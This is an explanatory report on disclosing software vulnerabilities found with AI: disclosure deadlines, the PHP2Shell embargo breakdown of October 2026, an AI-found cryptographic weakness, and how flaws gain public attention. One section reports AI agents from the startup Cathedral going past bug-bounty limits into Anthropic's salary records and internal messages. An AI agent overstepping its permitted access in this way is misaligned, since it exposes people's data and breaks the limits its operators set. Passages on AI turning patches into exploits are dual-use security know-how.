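The figure of 168 days (24 weeks) is much less certain than the general result. It comes from a game with two flaws, and with only one flaw the best head start is 12 weeks. The cost of delay is assumed, and a panel of five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly chances from test results.

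The game also has only one laboratory, so attackers get the new model only when that laboratory releases it. Actual attackers might steal it or download a competitor's model, and a company can't give defenders a 24-week head start if a free equivalent appears in week 20. Anthropic waited nine weeks before releasing Fable 5 to the public, and the public version had filters, which the game doesn't include.

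### Rules for whole systems

Riegler and colleagues call restricting a model "necessary but not sufficient", because what an attacker can do also depends on the harness. Their example is the June order, in which officials reacted to what one model had done with a particular request on a particular task. They restricted the model without a shared way of measuring how much it had added.

A company's own tests can't establish before release how dangerous a model might become, since someone with a better harness may get more out of it. Riegler and colleagues admit that this uncertainty is also the best reason for restricting access.

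They propose that whoever builds a harness and controls how it behaves should have a duty to assess the complete system, and that anyone who publishes a hacking score should say how much of it comes from the model and how much from the harness. European law doesn't clearly cover harness builders. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on those who provide, deploy, import or distribute AI systems, but a company that builds a harness for its own use may never put it on the market. Under EU guidance, someone who modifies a model can also count as its provider if they use more than about a third of the original training compute, but building a harness uses no training compute.

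Better measurements would have helped in June. They would also help a hospital comparing security products learn whether it was paying for a capable model or for ordinary scanning tools with a model attached. But they wouldn't stop an attack, because a harness is only software and criminals won't file assessments of theirs. Riegler and colleagues accept this and want the new duty to apply alongside restrictions on models.

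## Disclosing vulnerabilities that AI has found

Anyone who finds a flaw, whether with a restricted model or a free one, has to decide whom to tell. Telling the public shows attackers where to look, but staying silent leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it.

### Everyone, the maker or nobody

Suppose the researcher who found the caption flaw in Pixmill, the invented picture library, posts every detail online the same afternoon. This is *full disclosure*, which *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (Neef, Schlunke and Hennig, 2025) defines as publishing a flaw without notifying the party it affects. Supporters distrust software makers, who may put off a repair for years if nobody is watching. Users who know about the flaw can at least stop opening pictures from strangers. If criminals already know about it, publication also takes away their advantage. But it gives the details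 to every other criminal before a fix exists.

The researcher chose *coordinated disclosure*, writing privately to the maintainers first so that users could get the fix before most attackers learned the details. This works only if the maintainers respond and no attacker finds the flaw in the meantime.

*Non-disclosure* means telling neither the maker nor the public. Rescorla gave the best argument for it, which is that a flaw no attacker would have found does no harm until somebody reveals it. Intelligence services have a different reason, since an unfixed flaw can give them access to a target for years. The US government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding which flaws to keep secret and which to report. These secrets can leak. The WannaCry attack of 2017 used an exploit that, according to Microsoft, was stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

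Neef and colleagues found that adoption of coordinated disclosure among the 40 companies in Germany's main stock index rose from 50% in 2023 to over 90% in 2025. Only a fifth of the companies answered their survey. Those that did gave legal obligations as one reason for adopting it, and complained about staff shortages and the uneven quality of reports.

### Ninety days

Without a deadline, a slow maker could use coordination to keep a flaw hidden. The best-known rules are those of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days in Google's and other companies' products. It gives the maker 90 days to release a fix. If the fix comes out by then, the team waits 30 days after its release before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install it. If there is no fix after 90 days, the team publishes anyway, though it may allow up to two more weeks when a fix is nearly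 ready. The limit is seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using.

Pixmill's maintainers received their report on 5 March, so their deadline would be 3 June. They released the fix on 24 April, so Project Zero would publish the details on 24 May. The photo app's user, who updated on 20 May, would be safe four days before publication.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of earlier public notices. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the names of the maker and product, the date of the report and the deadline, but doesn't describe the flaw. The notice is meant for companies that build other people's software into their own products and often pass on fixes late. The developers of Pixmill's photo app would know by 12 March to expect a fix, but attackers would also know that there was a flaw to find.

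Keeping the write-up private for 30 days after a fix protects users less than it used to, because a patch reveals the flaw it repairs, and Mythos Preview has turned some patches into exploits within hours. The delay still hinders attackers without a good model, but those who have one can start working on an exploit as soon as the fix is visible.

### Too many reports and too little time

Deadlines suit a researcher who sends one report at a time. If somebody sends Pixmill's volunteers 300 valid reports on the same day, each with a 90-day limit, the volunteers have to fix more than three flaws a day to meet the deadlines. They will probably miss many of them, and the details of each flaw they haven't fixed in time will go online.

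Many reports also turn out to be worthless. The security team for PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, published 15 CVEs between 1 July and mid-October 2026. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the team also worked through more than 100 reports in that period that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026), a member of the team, writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that nobody gives a verdict on a report until a team member has read it and tried to reproduce it. A false report can therefore take as much work as a real one.

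Finders who send unchecked reports leave maintainers to check them. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI introduced a programme that uses AI to search open-source projects for vulnerabilities, and promised that security engineers would review the findings before maintainers received them. But review takes time, which delays reports of real flaws as well as false ones. Anthropic has had confirmed findings that it had not yet reported, and has sent maintainers thousands of others that no outside firm had checked.

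Better models also make it more likely that somebody else will find the flaw during the 90 days. If the chance of this is *r* each week, the chance that the flaw is still secret after *t* weeks is

(1 − *r*)ᵗ

Ninety days is about 13 weeks. If the weekly chance *r* of the flaw becoming known is 1%, it stays secret for the whole period 88% of the time. If *r* is 10%, it stays secret only 25% of the time. Nobody has a reliable figure for *r*, which must be far higher for Linux than for an obscure library.

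Duplicate discovery and fast exploits are reasons to shorten deadlines, but the volume of reports is a reason to lengthen them. A large company can meet a short deadline by assigning more engineers, while a volunteer may need the finder to send fewer reports or supply tested patches. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises volunteers to acknowledge a report quickly and promise only what they can deliver. It also warns that GitHub's private advisory form has no field for a disclosure date, so the maintainer and the finder have to agree on one themselves.

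### Three policies and an opt-in scanner

Google applies Project Zero's disclosure rules to the flaws its Big Sleep agent finds. Anthropic adopted similar limits in the spring of 2026. When Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes of their secret files in April, they promised to release each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw, which allows 90 days for the fix and 45 more for users to install it.

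OpenAI's rules are looser, with no fixed deadline by default. When the company introduced its Aardvark agent in October 2025, it said that rigid timelines can put pressure on developers. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that people or AI find in open-source and commercial software, including programs OpenAI uses itself. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) argued that coordinated disclosure would become necessary as AI systems improved.

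| Company | Time to fix | Wait between fix and details | What the public learns before a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 90 days | 30 days | The maker, the product, the report date and the deadline |
| Anthropic | 90 days | Up to 45 days | Usually nothing, though it published fingerprints for some findings |
| OpenAI | No fixed limit by default | No fixed period | Nothing by default |

OpenAI's approach is easier on a volunteer with a hundred reports to read. It works poorly with a rich company that ignores reports, because it sets no date on which the company's customers will learn of the flaw. Google's rules put more pressure on such a company but are harder on the volunteer. A sensible policy would probably treat volunteers and rich companies differently. None of these policies binds an outsider who uses a downloaded model to find a flaw.

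Anthropic took another approach with OSS Scanner, a service it launched in autumn 2026 to find vulnerabilities in open-source projects whose maintainers opt in. The reports go to people who have asked for them, which helps with the volume of reports when human review is the slowest step. But maintainers who sign up are likely to be the more active ones. An abandoned library that thousands of programs still use has nobody to opt in, so the service won't cover it, though attackers can still scan it.

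### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The best test so far of coordinated disclosure for AI findings involved two PHP flaws that security specialists nicknamed PHP2Shell. The flaws were in basic parts of the language, its memory management and error handling. Under the right conditions, either could let an attacker run code on a web server without a password.

- In 2024, while repairing a flaw from an outside audit, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory problem. Nobody knew a way to exploit it and every proposed fix had serious drawbacks, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".
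- On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under OpenAI's programme. It reported a way to run code remotely on 11 August. According to an October statement, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported the same root cause independently on the same day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August.
- Over the next two months, PHP's developers wrote the fixes and gave them in advance to the organisations that package PHP for users. All of them accepted an *embargo*, a promise to keep quiet until an agreed time.
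- On 16 October one of the original researchers told the software company Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says the company found the flaw by itself that night.
- On 17 October attackers made the first attempts that anyone has reported, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.
- On 20 October the two CVE numbers began circulating online. Calif also posted a video of its exploit by mistake, as Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports. The PHP team brought its release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October.
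- At 07:41 UTC on 21 October, Chainguard published software containing the fix, more than six hours early. The official release followed that day, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.
- On 26 October CISA added both flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.
- On 28 October an attacker succeeded against a decoy server run by the monitoring company GreyNoise. The same day, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws, compromising 24 firewalls.
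- By 19 November PHP had patched seven more critical flaws. One was a result of an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

A person had noticed the cause of one of the flaws in 2024, but without a working route to an attack, the developers never agreed on a repair. Calif's exploit ended the argument by showing that an outsider could use the flaw to take over a test server, so it could no longer be dismissed as theoretical. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) is therefore only partly right to present the case as proof that AI can find critical flaws people had missed for decades.

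### Who broke the silence

The person who posted the CVE numbers on the forum Hacker News later apologised, though others were also leaking information. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the user had wanted to warn people who update PHP on a four-week cycle and had not known about the embargo.

Chainguard knew about the embargo and broke it deliberately. Barnes (2026) gives Lorenc's reasons in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. The company had found the flaw and built an exploit with little effort, using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt, and a good deal of information was already public. Lorenc also says that several security vendors had confirmed attacks in the wild, which would permit an early release under the usual guidelines. Redmond (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Security Release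 Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* that PHP had reserved the right in its advance notice to release early if details leaked or attacks appeared.

Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that the vendors had seen only failed probes, and that Chainguard had not told the PHP team. Lorenc says Chainguard notified the disclosure group immediately. Barnes agrees with Adermann and argues that no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it, because somebody is always probing.

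Lorenc's best argument doesn't depend on the disputed attacks. If Chainguard could find the flaw in one night, so could a criminal who had heard the same rumour. But an early release makes that criminal's job even easier. Chainguard offered its builds to everyone, but most PHP users get theirs from other suppliers, who were still packaging the fix. For six hours, attackers could study the fix while most users could not install it. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, who worked on the fixes for the PHP Foundation, points out that people can now turn even a compiled program into an exploit much faster than before. Protecting some users six hours earlier did not justify that risk.

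It is hard to show that the early release caused any attacks. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) dates the first related scan to 08:36 UTC on 21 October, 55 minutes after Chainguard published. But GreyNoise's count begins that day, and the CVE numbers had been public since the previous afternoon.

### What ten weeks of secrecy achieved

PHP's developers had 71 days between Calif's report and the release, within a 90-day limit. They needed much of that time because PHP distributes source code, while most people install versions that Debian, Red Hat, Docker and others build from it. The developers also helped prepare fixes for old versions they no longer support, and companies such as Cloudflare wrote filters that could protect unpatched sites. Publishing the flaw immediately in August would have made it public while websites running PHP had no fix.

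The secret became harder to keep as more people learned it. Adermann says that close to 100 vendors were working to the embargo. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance that none would leak is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The 1% figure is invented, but a leak becomes likely with enough partners, even if they are careful. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, describes the process as a model of cooperation that broke down at the last moment. With so many participants, one should expect a breakdown near the end. Future teams could tell most partners only a day or two before release, but those partners would have less time to build and test their versions.

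The attempts of 17 October are harder to explain, because they came three days before the CVE numbers spread. Somebody may have leaked the details privately or found the flaw independently, or someone who knew about it legitimately may have been testing servers.

At first the attacks mostly failed. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) says that two days after the release, dozens of experts knew of no successful ones. The security company Sophos had reported a success and then retracted it. Most of the exploits shared online worked only in laboratory conditions, and Dusch found that several needed a specially altered copy of PHP. Ordinary servers have a standard defence against them, which places a program's data at unpredictable positions in memory. By 28 October GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts against its decoys and confirmed two successes, both from the same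 address.

That defence gave users about a week to update, but many did not. On 22 October, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million services running affected versions and about one million running a fixed version. Some of the 41 million may have had other protection. Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

Secrecy therefore worked until the fix was nearly ready, but it did little to protect people who don't update. Chainguard's night of searching also raises doubt about how much secrecy can protect in future. According to Lorenc, a rumour that named a very large program but gave no technical details was all Chainguard needed.

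### Announcing a result and withholding it

Warning people about a vulnerability without giving details is sometimes better than saying nothing. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that, while testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

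According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

Ordinary coordinated disclosure would fit this case badly. A cryptographic algorithm has no single maker who can release a fix. Ninety days would also be far too short, because replacing an algorithm means changing countless products, some of which will stay in use for decades. Eavesdroppers can store encrypted messages now and read them once they have a method, so organisations with long-lived secrets benefit from an early warning. The announcement gives everyone a reason to hurry but withholds the mathematics from attackers.

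It also requires a great deal of public trust. The best outside evidence comes from Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence service, whose mathematicians could recognise a false result. But it learned of the discovery from a US briefing and has not published its reasoning. As further evidence, the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks on 2 December to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the new standards. The switch is expensive, so the NSA would be unlikely to request this without good cause.

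Outsiders will be able to check whether the two companies switch by mid-2027, but not how serious the weaknesses are, which is what a bank most needs to know. The word "weakness" covers flaws of very different severity. Suppose the best known attack on a cipher takes 2¹²⁸ steps. A method that needs 2¹²⁰ steps is 256 times faster and would be a real mathematical discovery, but nobody could carry it out. A method that needs 2⁶⁰ steps would be an emergency.

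If the attacks were practical, the companies could prove more without revealing their methods, for instance by decrypting a message that independent cryptographers had prepared. They cannot do this with an attack that would take longer than the age of the universe. Publishing cryptographic hashes of the proofs would establish the date of the discovery, but not that the proofs were correct.

Even a vague announcement helps rival researchers, who now know that there is something to find in algorithms people currently use and that the post-quantum standards are the wrong place to look. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, which is common in online finance. This reassures banks but also narrows the search. A new attack on a cipher should be much harder to find than a bug in PHP,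 though two companies have already found one separately. The announcement was probably still right, since governments and companies need years to replace their cryptography and few would start without a reason. But its value depends on them switching before someone else repeats the work.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

Disclosure rules are usually written for someone who found the flaw in a private copy of the software. They are stricter for anyone who tests a company's live systems, because those systems hold other people's data. A bug bounty gives outsiders permission to test, but only within stated limits.

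In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said it had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug bounty rules. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

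Both accounts may be partly true. The agents did get in, so Cathedral had found a real weakness. But neither company's description of the damage is independent evidence. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making the intrusion sound small, and Cathedral has just as obvious an interest in making it sound large, since a startup gains customers by breaking into a famous AI company.

The dispute about rules is harder to settle. Real attackers enter through suppliers' software, so a test that excludes it would miss one of the most likely routes. But Anthropic's permission may not cover a supplier's product, and neither its employees nor its customers had agreed to let Cathedral's agents reach their records. Bounty programmes commonly require researchers to stop once they have proved a flaw exists. If entry alone would have proved the flaw here, going on to salary records is hard to defend, however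 useful the result.

Agents make such limits easier to break. A human tester who opens a folder of salaries can recognise it and close it, but an agent working at speed may have copied the folder before anyone looks. The data is then exposed even if the researcher meant well, so the people who run the agent need to build the stopping point into its harness beforehand.

### What the law requires

European law leaves most of these choices to the finder and the manufacturer. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's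 cybersecurity agency. The duty also covers products that were on sale before the Act.

China's 2021 regulations require makers of network products to report a vulnerability to the government within two days of learning of it, even if no one has exploited it.

The EU requires reports only of flaws that attackers are already exploiting, which keeps most unfixed flaws out of government files that could be stolen. In October 2023, while the Cyber Resilience Act was still a draft, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that spies could get at the reports or that governments could use them for surveillance. The final law lets authorities delay passing on a report for security reasons, but it kept the 24-hour reporting limit.

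The PHP case shows that CISA and the EU define "exploited" differently. CISA's catalogue counts failed attempts as exploitation. The EU's definition requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission, so the failed probes of mid-October probably did not trigger the duty to report. A firewall maker that learned on 28 October that hackers had used the flaws to compromise its customers' devices would have had until the next day to send a warning. The duty begins only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation, so a company that doesn't watch for attacks may never have anything to report.

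## What makes a security flaw widely discussed

*GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) reports that an average of 212 new CVEs appear each day. Hardly anyone outside the security profession hears about most of them. The PHP flaws of October 2026 were an exception, as were a few older flaws that people still know by their nicknames.

*Public attention* is the volume of news coverage, posts, comments and searches that a flaw attracts. Researchers can count it, whereas the importance of a flaw is a matter of judgement. But every way of counting leaves something out:

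| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | Stories about the flaw | How many people read each story |
| Posts | Messages that mention the flaw | People who read but never post |
| Reposts | Accounts that pass a message on | Whether a person or a bot did it, and whether they read it |
| Comments | The length of a discussion | How many people took part |
| Searches | People looking for information | Why they looked, and anyone who learned enough from a headline |
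| Activity on code-sharing sites | Programmers who save or copy code related to the flaw | The general public, and flaws with no public code |

For *Multiple social platforms reveal actionable signals for software vulnerability awareness* (2020), Shrestha, Sathanur and colleagues collected posts from Twitter, Reddit and the code-sharing site GitHub between January 2015 and September 2017. They searched for CVE numbers, so a post that used only a flaw's nickname did not count. The average Reddit discussion had 118 posts from 61 participants. Studies like this have become harder because Twitter (now X) and Reddit restricted free access to their data in 2023.

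### Attention, severity, exploitation and novelty

A flaw can be famous without being severe, exploited or scientifically new:

- **Severity:** Badlock, a 2016 flaw in file-sharing software, had weeks of publicity but turned out to be much less serious than many people had feared.
- **Exploitation:** The PHP flaws were already in the news when dozens of experts still knew of no successful attack.
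- **Novelty:** Heartbleed, probably the most famous flaw of all, came from a simple coding error of a kind that programmers had been making since the 1970s.

Severe flaws can also go almost unnoticed, and attackers exploit many flaws that few people discuss.

### Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014 the Finnish security company Codenomicon announced a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that encrypted traffic for about half a million websites. A team at Google had found it at almost the same time. The flaw resembled the one in Pixmill, the invented picture library, except that it let an attacker read memory instead of overwriting it. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim it was much longer, and get back whatever was stored next to it in memory, which might include passwords or the site's secret keys.

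Codenomicon named the flaw Heartbleed after the "heartbeat" feature that contained the faulty code, and gave it a professionally designed logo and its own website. *The Heartbleed bug*, an academic analysis of 87 news items from the first week, argues that the name, logo and website all shaped the coverage. It also argues that the security industry profits from public fear, since many of the news items pointed readers towards products that might protect them. The flaw exposed passwords on half a million websites, so it would have been news whatever it was called. The analysis can't show how much of the coverage the branding caused, because it doesn't compare Heartbleed with a similar flaw that had no logo.

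Later that month, Pew Research Center's *Main Findings* (2014) surveyed 1,501 American adults. Of those who used the internet, 64% had heard of Heartbleed, and 39% (about 61% of those who had heard of it) said they had changed passwords or closed accounts because of it. This is a large response to a programming error, though some of the password changes may have been wasted, because a thief could steal the new password too if the website had not yet repaired its software.

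Heartbleed still drew only modest attention by the standards of ordinary news. Only 19% of adults had heard "a lot" about it, compared with 46% for the tensions between Russia and Ukraine. Among internet users, 48% of those with a college education took action in response, compared with 31% of those with a high school education or less.

Other researchers soon copied Heartbleed's branding. When a serious flaw in the Unix program Bash appeared later in 2014, one researcher joked that the bug wouldn't be big until it had a logo. Another promptly supplied a logo and the name Shellshock, according to Axios' *How Heartbleed turned vulnerabilities into brands* (2019). Later branded flaws included Ghost, Stagefright, Meltdown and Spectre.

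### Do named flaws get fixed sooner?

The security company Secunia argued that publicity decided which flaws software makers repaired. The Register's *Start stockpiling tinned beans and ammo* reports its figures for OpenSSL flaws from 2014. After Heartbleed, more than 100 companies patched 600 products within 40 days. Another flaw, disclosed in August, affected at least 200 products, but about a month later their makers had patched only 75. Secunia considered the two flaws comparable in severity and blamed the difference on the second flaw's lack of publicity.

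The third flaw weakens this argument. It became public in June, was much less famous than Heartbleed, and still led to patches for 800 products. Perhaps software makers were watching OpenSSL closely after April and had lost interest by August. Secunia also gives no total for the products that Heartbleed affected, so it isn't possible to compare what share of affected products companies patched for each flaw.

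Cris Thomas, who worked on IBM's security testing team, told Axios in 2019 that the team rarely found Heartbleed or most other branded flaws any more, but still found "boring old MS08-067 and MS17-010 all the time". Those are Microsoft's labels for fixes from 2008 and 2017. If Thomas's experience is typical, attackers can keep using unbranded flaws long after the branded ones have mostly disappeared.

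But MS17-010 was well known. It repaired the flaw used in the WannaCry attack, which made news worldwide, and the exploit for that flaw had a memorable name, EternalBlue. The type of machine may matter more than the name. Heartbleed affected web servers, which someone usually maintains, while the two Microsoft flaws remain on old Windows computers that people have neglected or can't easily update. A name probably helps get a flaw fixed, but these figures can't show by how much.

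### Badlock

In late March 2016 the German company SerNet announced that a "crucial security bug" affected Windows and Samba, free software that lets other systems share files with Windows machines. A SerNet employee had found the flaw, and fixes were due on 12 April. SerNet gave the flaw a name, a logo, a website and a Twitter hashtag but published no technical details, according to The Register's *Bug hype haters gonna hate hate hate* (2016).

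Many people expected Badlock to let strangers run code on other people's machines. Threatpost's *Badlock vulnerability falls flat against its hype* reports that it let an attacker who could get between two computers interfere with their communications, or let an attacker crash a machine. Microsoft rated its part of the problem "important" rather than "critical", as Softpedia's *Badlock faciliated MitM and DDoS attacks* notes. The flaw still needed fixing, but it didn't justify three weeks of anxiety.

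SerNet co-founder Johannes Loxen defended the early warning on the grounds that everyone would have to patch. Sophos quotes him as calling the marketing benefit "a side effect of course". Advance notice can be useful. In *On Badlock for Samba (CVE-2016-2118) and Windows (CVE-2016-0128)* (2016), Rapid7 hoped that administrators had used the time to clear their schedules. eWeek's *Badlock Flaw Disclosed as Microsoft Issues 13 Security Advisories* reports that the case was something of a success for the Linux company Red Hat.

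The mistake was to suggest how serious the flaw was without publishing anything others could check. Google's Project Zero now gives early notice too, but names only the product and the dates, which lets administrators prepare without leading them to expect a disaster.

### Posts as a warning of attacks

If people discussed dangerous flaws more than harmless ones, defenders could use public attention to decide what to fix first. Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitraș were among the first to try this, in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*. They collected 1.1 billion security-related tweets from 2014, but only 287,717, or about one in 3,800, mentioned a CVE number. Dumitraș (2015) estimates that only about 32,000 users discussed exploits. With so few users, a small group of fake accounts could make a flaw look important, so the researchers also tested their system against manipulation.

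What people write may be more useful than how much they write. In *Analyzing the Perceived Severity of Cybersecurity Threats Reported on Social Media* (2019), Zong, Ritter and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, to judge whether tweets described a severe threat. They used these judgements to train a program, which then ranked 1,409 flaws by the most alarming tweet about each one. All the tweets were posted at least five days before the flaw was entered in the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers compared this ranking with one based on the number of tweets and one based on the official severity scores, which came out later.

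| Flaws ranked by | Rated high or critical, of the top 50 | Known exploit, of the top 10 | Known exploit, of the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of tweets | 43 | 7 | 21 |
| Number of tweets | 34 | 6 | 19 |
| Official severity score | Not applicable | 1 | 16 |
| Chance | About 31 | About 1 | About 10 |

The number of tweets was only slightly better than chance at identifying severe flaws, but much better at identifying flaws with exploits. Similarly, CPO Magazine reports that the security company Kenna found Twitter mentions about twice as good as severity scores at predicting exploitation. However, some tweets reported attacks that had already begun. For example, a tweet about one of the top flaws in the study by Zong and colleagues, in Adobe's Flash Player, said that attackers were already using it.

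The same is true of *TIBlender* (2026), a system that monitors social media for threats. It detected eight flaws between 0.4 and 13.4 days before CISA added them to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. For all eight, the evidence it collected included confirmed exploitation, so the system seems to have detected attacks rather than predicted them.

Akhoundali and colleagues measured attention on GitHub instead. Researchers often publish proofs of concept and exploits there, and other users can bookmark the code with a "star" or make their own copy, called a fork. The GitHub Popularity Metric (GPM) of a flaw *c* is

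GPM(*c*) = number of different users who created, starred or forked code for *c*

Each user counts once, however many copies they make. The researchers found that a score of 12 best separated exploited flaws from the rest. By February 2026, 2,012 flaws had scored at least 12, and 873 of these (43%) were on lists of known exploited vulnerabilities. Only about 1.4% of all CVEs were on those lists, so a flaw that scored at least 12 was roughly thirty times as likely to be listed as the average CVE.

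Popularity alone is still a poor guide to which flaws attackers use, because another 3,737 exploited flaws scored below 12 or had no code on GitHub. A company that fixed only the popular flaws would have missed 81% of those known to be exploited. Only about 2.5% of CVEs had any exploit code on GitHub that the researchers could count.

Akhoundali and colleagues also found that interest usually peaked before CISA listed a flaw. Across 412 flaws, the busiest 30 days before the listing averaged 176 interactions, compared with 14 for the busiest 30 days afterwards. They conclude that the metric is predictive. The timing does show that CISA's listing didn't cause the interest. But the comparison included only flaws with some activity in the month before listing, which favours the earlier period, and attacks may have begun well before CISA confirmed them. Popular exploit code may also help cause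 attacks, since criminals can copy it as easily as defenders can.

The metric may be hard to maintain. People can buy fake stars, and GitHub recently stopped showing which users had starred a project, so it is hard to count each person only once.

### Why some flaws spread

Researchers have measured some of the reasons people discuss one flaw more than another. Other reasons are plausible but untested. These reasons apply whether a person or an AI model found the flaw.

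Shrestha and colleagues found that tweets about high-severity flaws started significantly larger discussions than tweets about medium-severity ones. On Reddit, the difference in size could have been due to chance. Heng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures*, examined 312 Java-related flaws and called the crowd's reaction "oblivious to the vulnerability severity". They studied how software makers and developers fixed and announced flaws, not how many people talked about them, so their finding doesn't contradict the Twitter result.

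There is also good evidence that who posts about a flaw affects how widely it is discussed. Half of the 5,064 Twitter discussions in the study by Shrestha and colleagues had no more than two messages, and the largest had 329. A few accounts, including those of the security company FireEye and the news site The Hacker News, could spread news of a flaw much further. People also started larger discussions than bots did. Some of this may be selection, since a news site with many followers presumably posts about the flaws that were most likely to interest people anyway.

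*What it takes to get retweeted* (2018) tried to separate the influences on how often people repost tweets about security flaws. It sorted the tweets into alerts, patches, advisories, exploits and explanations of the cause, then used a statistical model to test the effects of the content, the sender, the tweet's technical features and the flaw itself. Several of these factors jointly affected reposting, so it would be a mistake to attribute a flaw's fame to any one of them.

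The best measurements of timing come from studies of Twitter in general. In *How Visibility and Divided Attention Constrain Social Contagion*, Hodas and Lerman (2012) found that people mostly repost messages while they are near the top of the feed. Highly connected users were less likely to pass on any particular message because they had so many others to read. News of a flaw competes for attention in the same way. Half of the Twitter discussions that Shrestha and colleagues followed ended within a day, so a flaw announced during a bigger story may never get another chance to be noticed. One famous flaw may also make journalists more interested in the next, as the CERT Coordination Center, a US group that helps researchers and software makers handle flaws, suggests in *Hype, Marketing, and Unwanted Attention*.

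A name that is easy to repeat plausibly makes a flaw more widely discussed, but these studies did not measure its effect separately. Heartbleed is easier to talk about than CVE-2019-0123, which is easily confused with CVE-2019-0132. Badlock is the best evidence that branding works. For three weeks nobody outside the project could discuss how the flaw worked, so the publicity during that time must have come from the name, the announcement and the importance of Windows.

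The evidence is mixed on whether flaws in familiar products get the most attention. Shrestha and colleagues counted 11,855 posts about flaws in Fedora, a version of Linux, and 728 about Adobe Acrobat, although Acrobat is far better known outside computing and had 213 more known flaws. This is probably because Fedora's developers do much of their work in public and the researchers counted GitHub activity as discussion. Familiarity may matter more to newspaper readers than to programmers, but counting posts by CVE number is a poor way to test this.

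A clear personal consequence probably also helps a flaw get attention. Zong and colleagues compare tweets about two flaws. One flaw, in a data-storage system made by EMC, scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but the tweet about it gave little more than the product's name and the technical type of flaw. The other, an iPhone flaw, scored only 5.4, but the tweet about it included a warning that it might expose users to attack on a Wi-Fi hotspot. The researchers' program rated the iPhone tweet far more alarming. The comparison shows that wording affects how serious a flaw sounds, but it doesn't show that alarming wording makes more people repeat the warning. Heartbleed had an additional advantage because ordinary people could respond to it by changing their passwords.

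### Talking to the same people

Discussion among specialists may never reach anybody else. *Echoes in the Digital Abyss* (Dennison, Contractor and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,159 Twitter users who had posted or reposted messages about security and privacy in 2022 and 2023. These users and their followers formed a network of 13.7 million accounts. A standard program for finding closely connected groups identified eight with more than 50 members, and every member of those groups was already taking part in security discussions. The network's modularity, a measure of how sharply it divides into separate groups, was 0.801. Values above about 0.4 usually indicate strong divisions.

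The method probably explains part of this result. The researchers gave weight to a connection only if it lay on a path between someone who reposted a message and the person who wrote it, so followers who only read messages had almost no way to join a group. They also left out the followers of most very large accounts, such as news organisations, which are the most likely to carry a story to the general public. A separate analysis of what the users posted about is better evidence, and it found that most of their shared interests were in security or technology.

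The study therefore supports only the conclusion that people who discuss security online mostly share an interest in it. It can't show how a flaw such as Heartbleed becomes known outside that group. News coverage is the obvious explanation, since 60% of American adults had heard of Heartbleed and very few of them are likely to have followed security researchers on Twitter.

### When publicity decides what to fix

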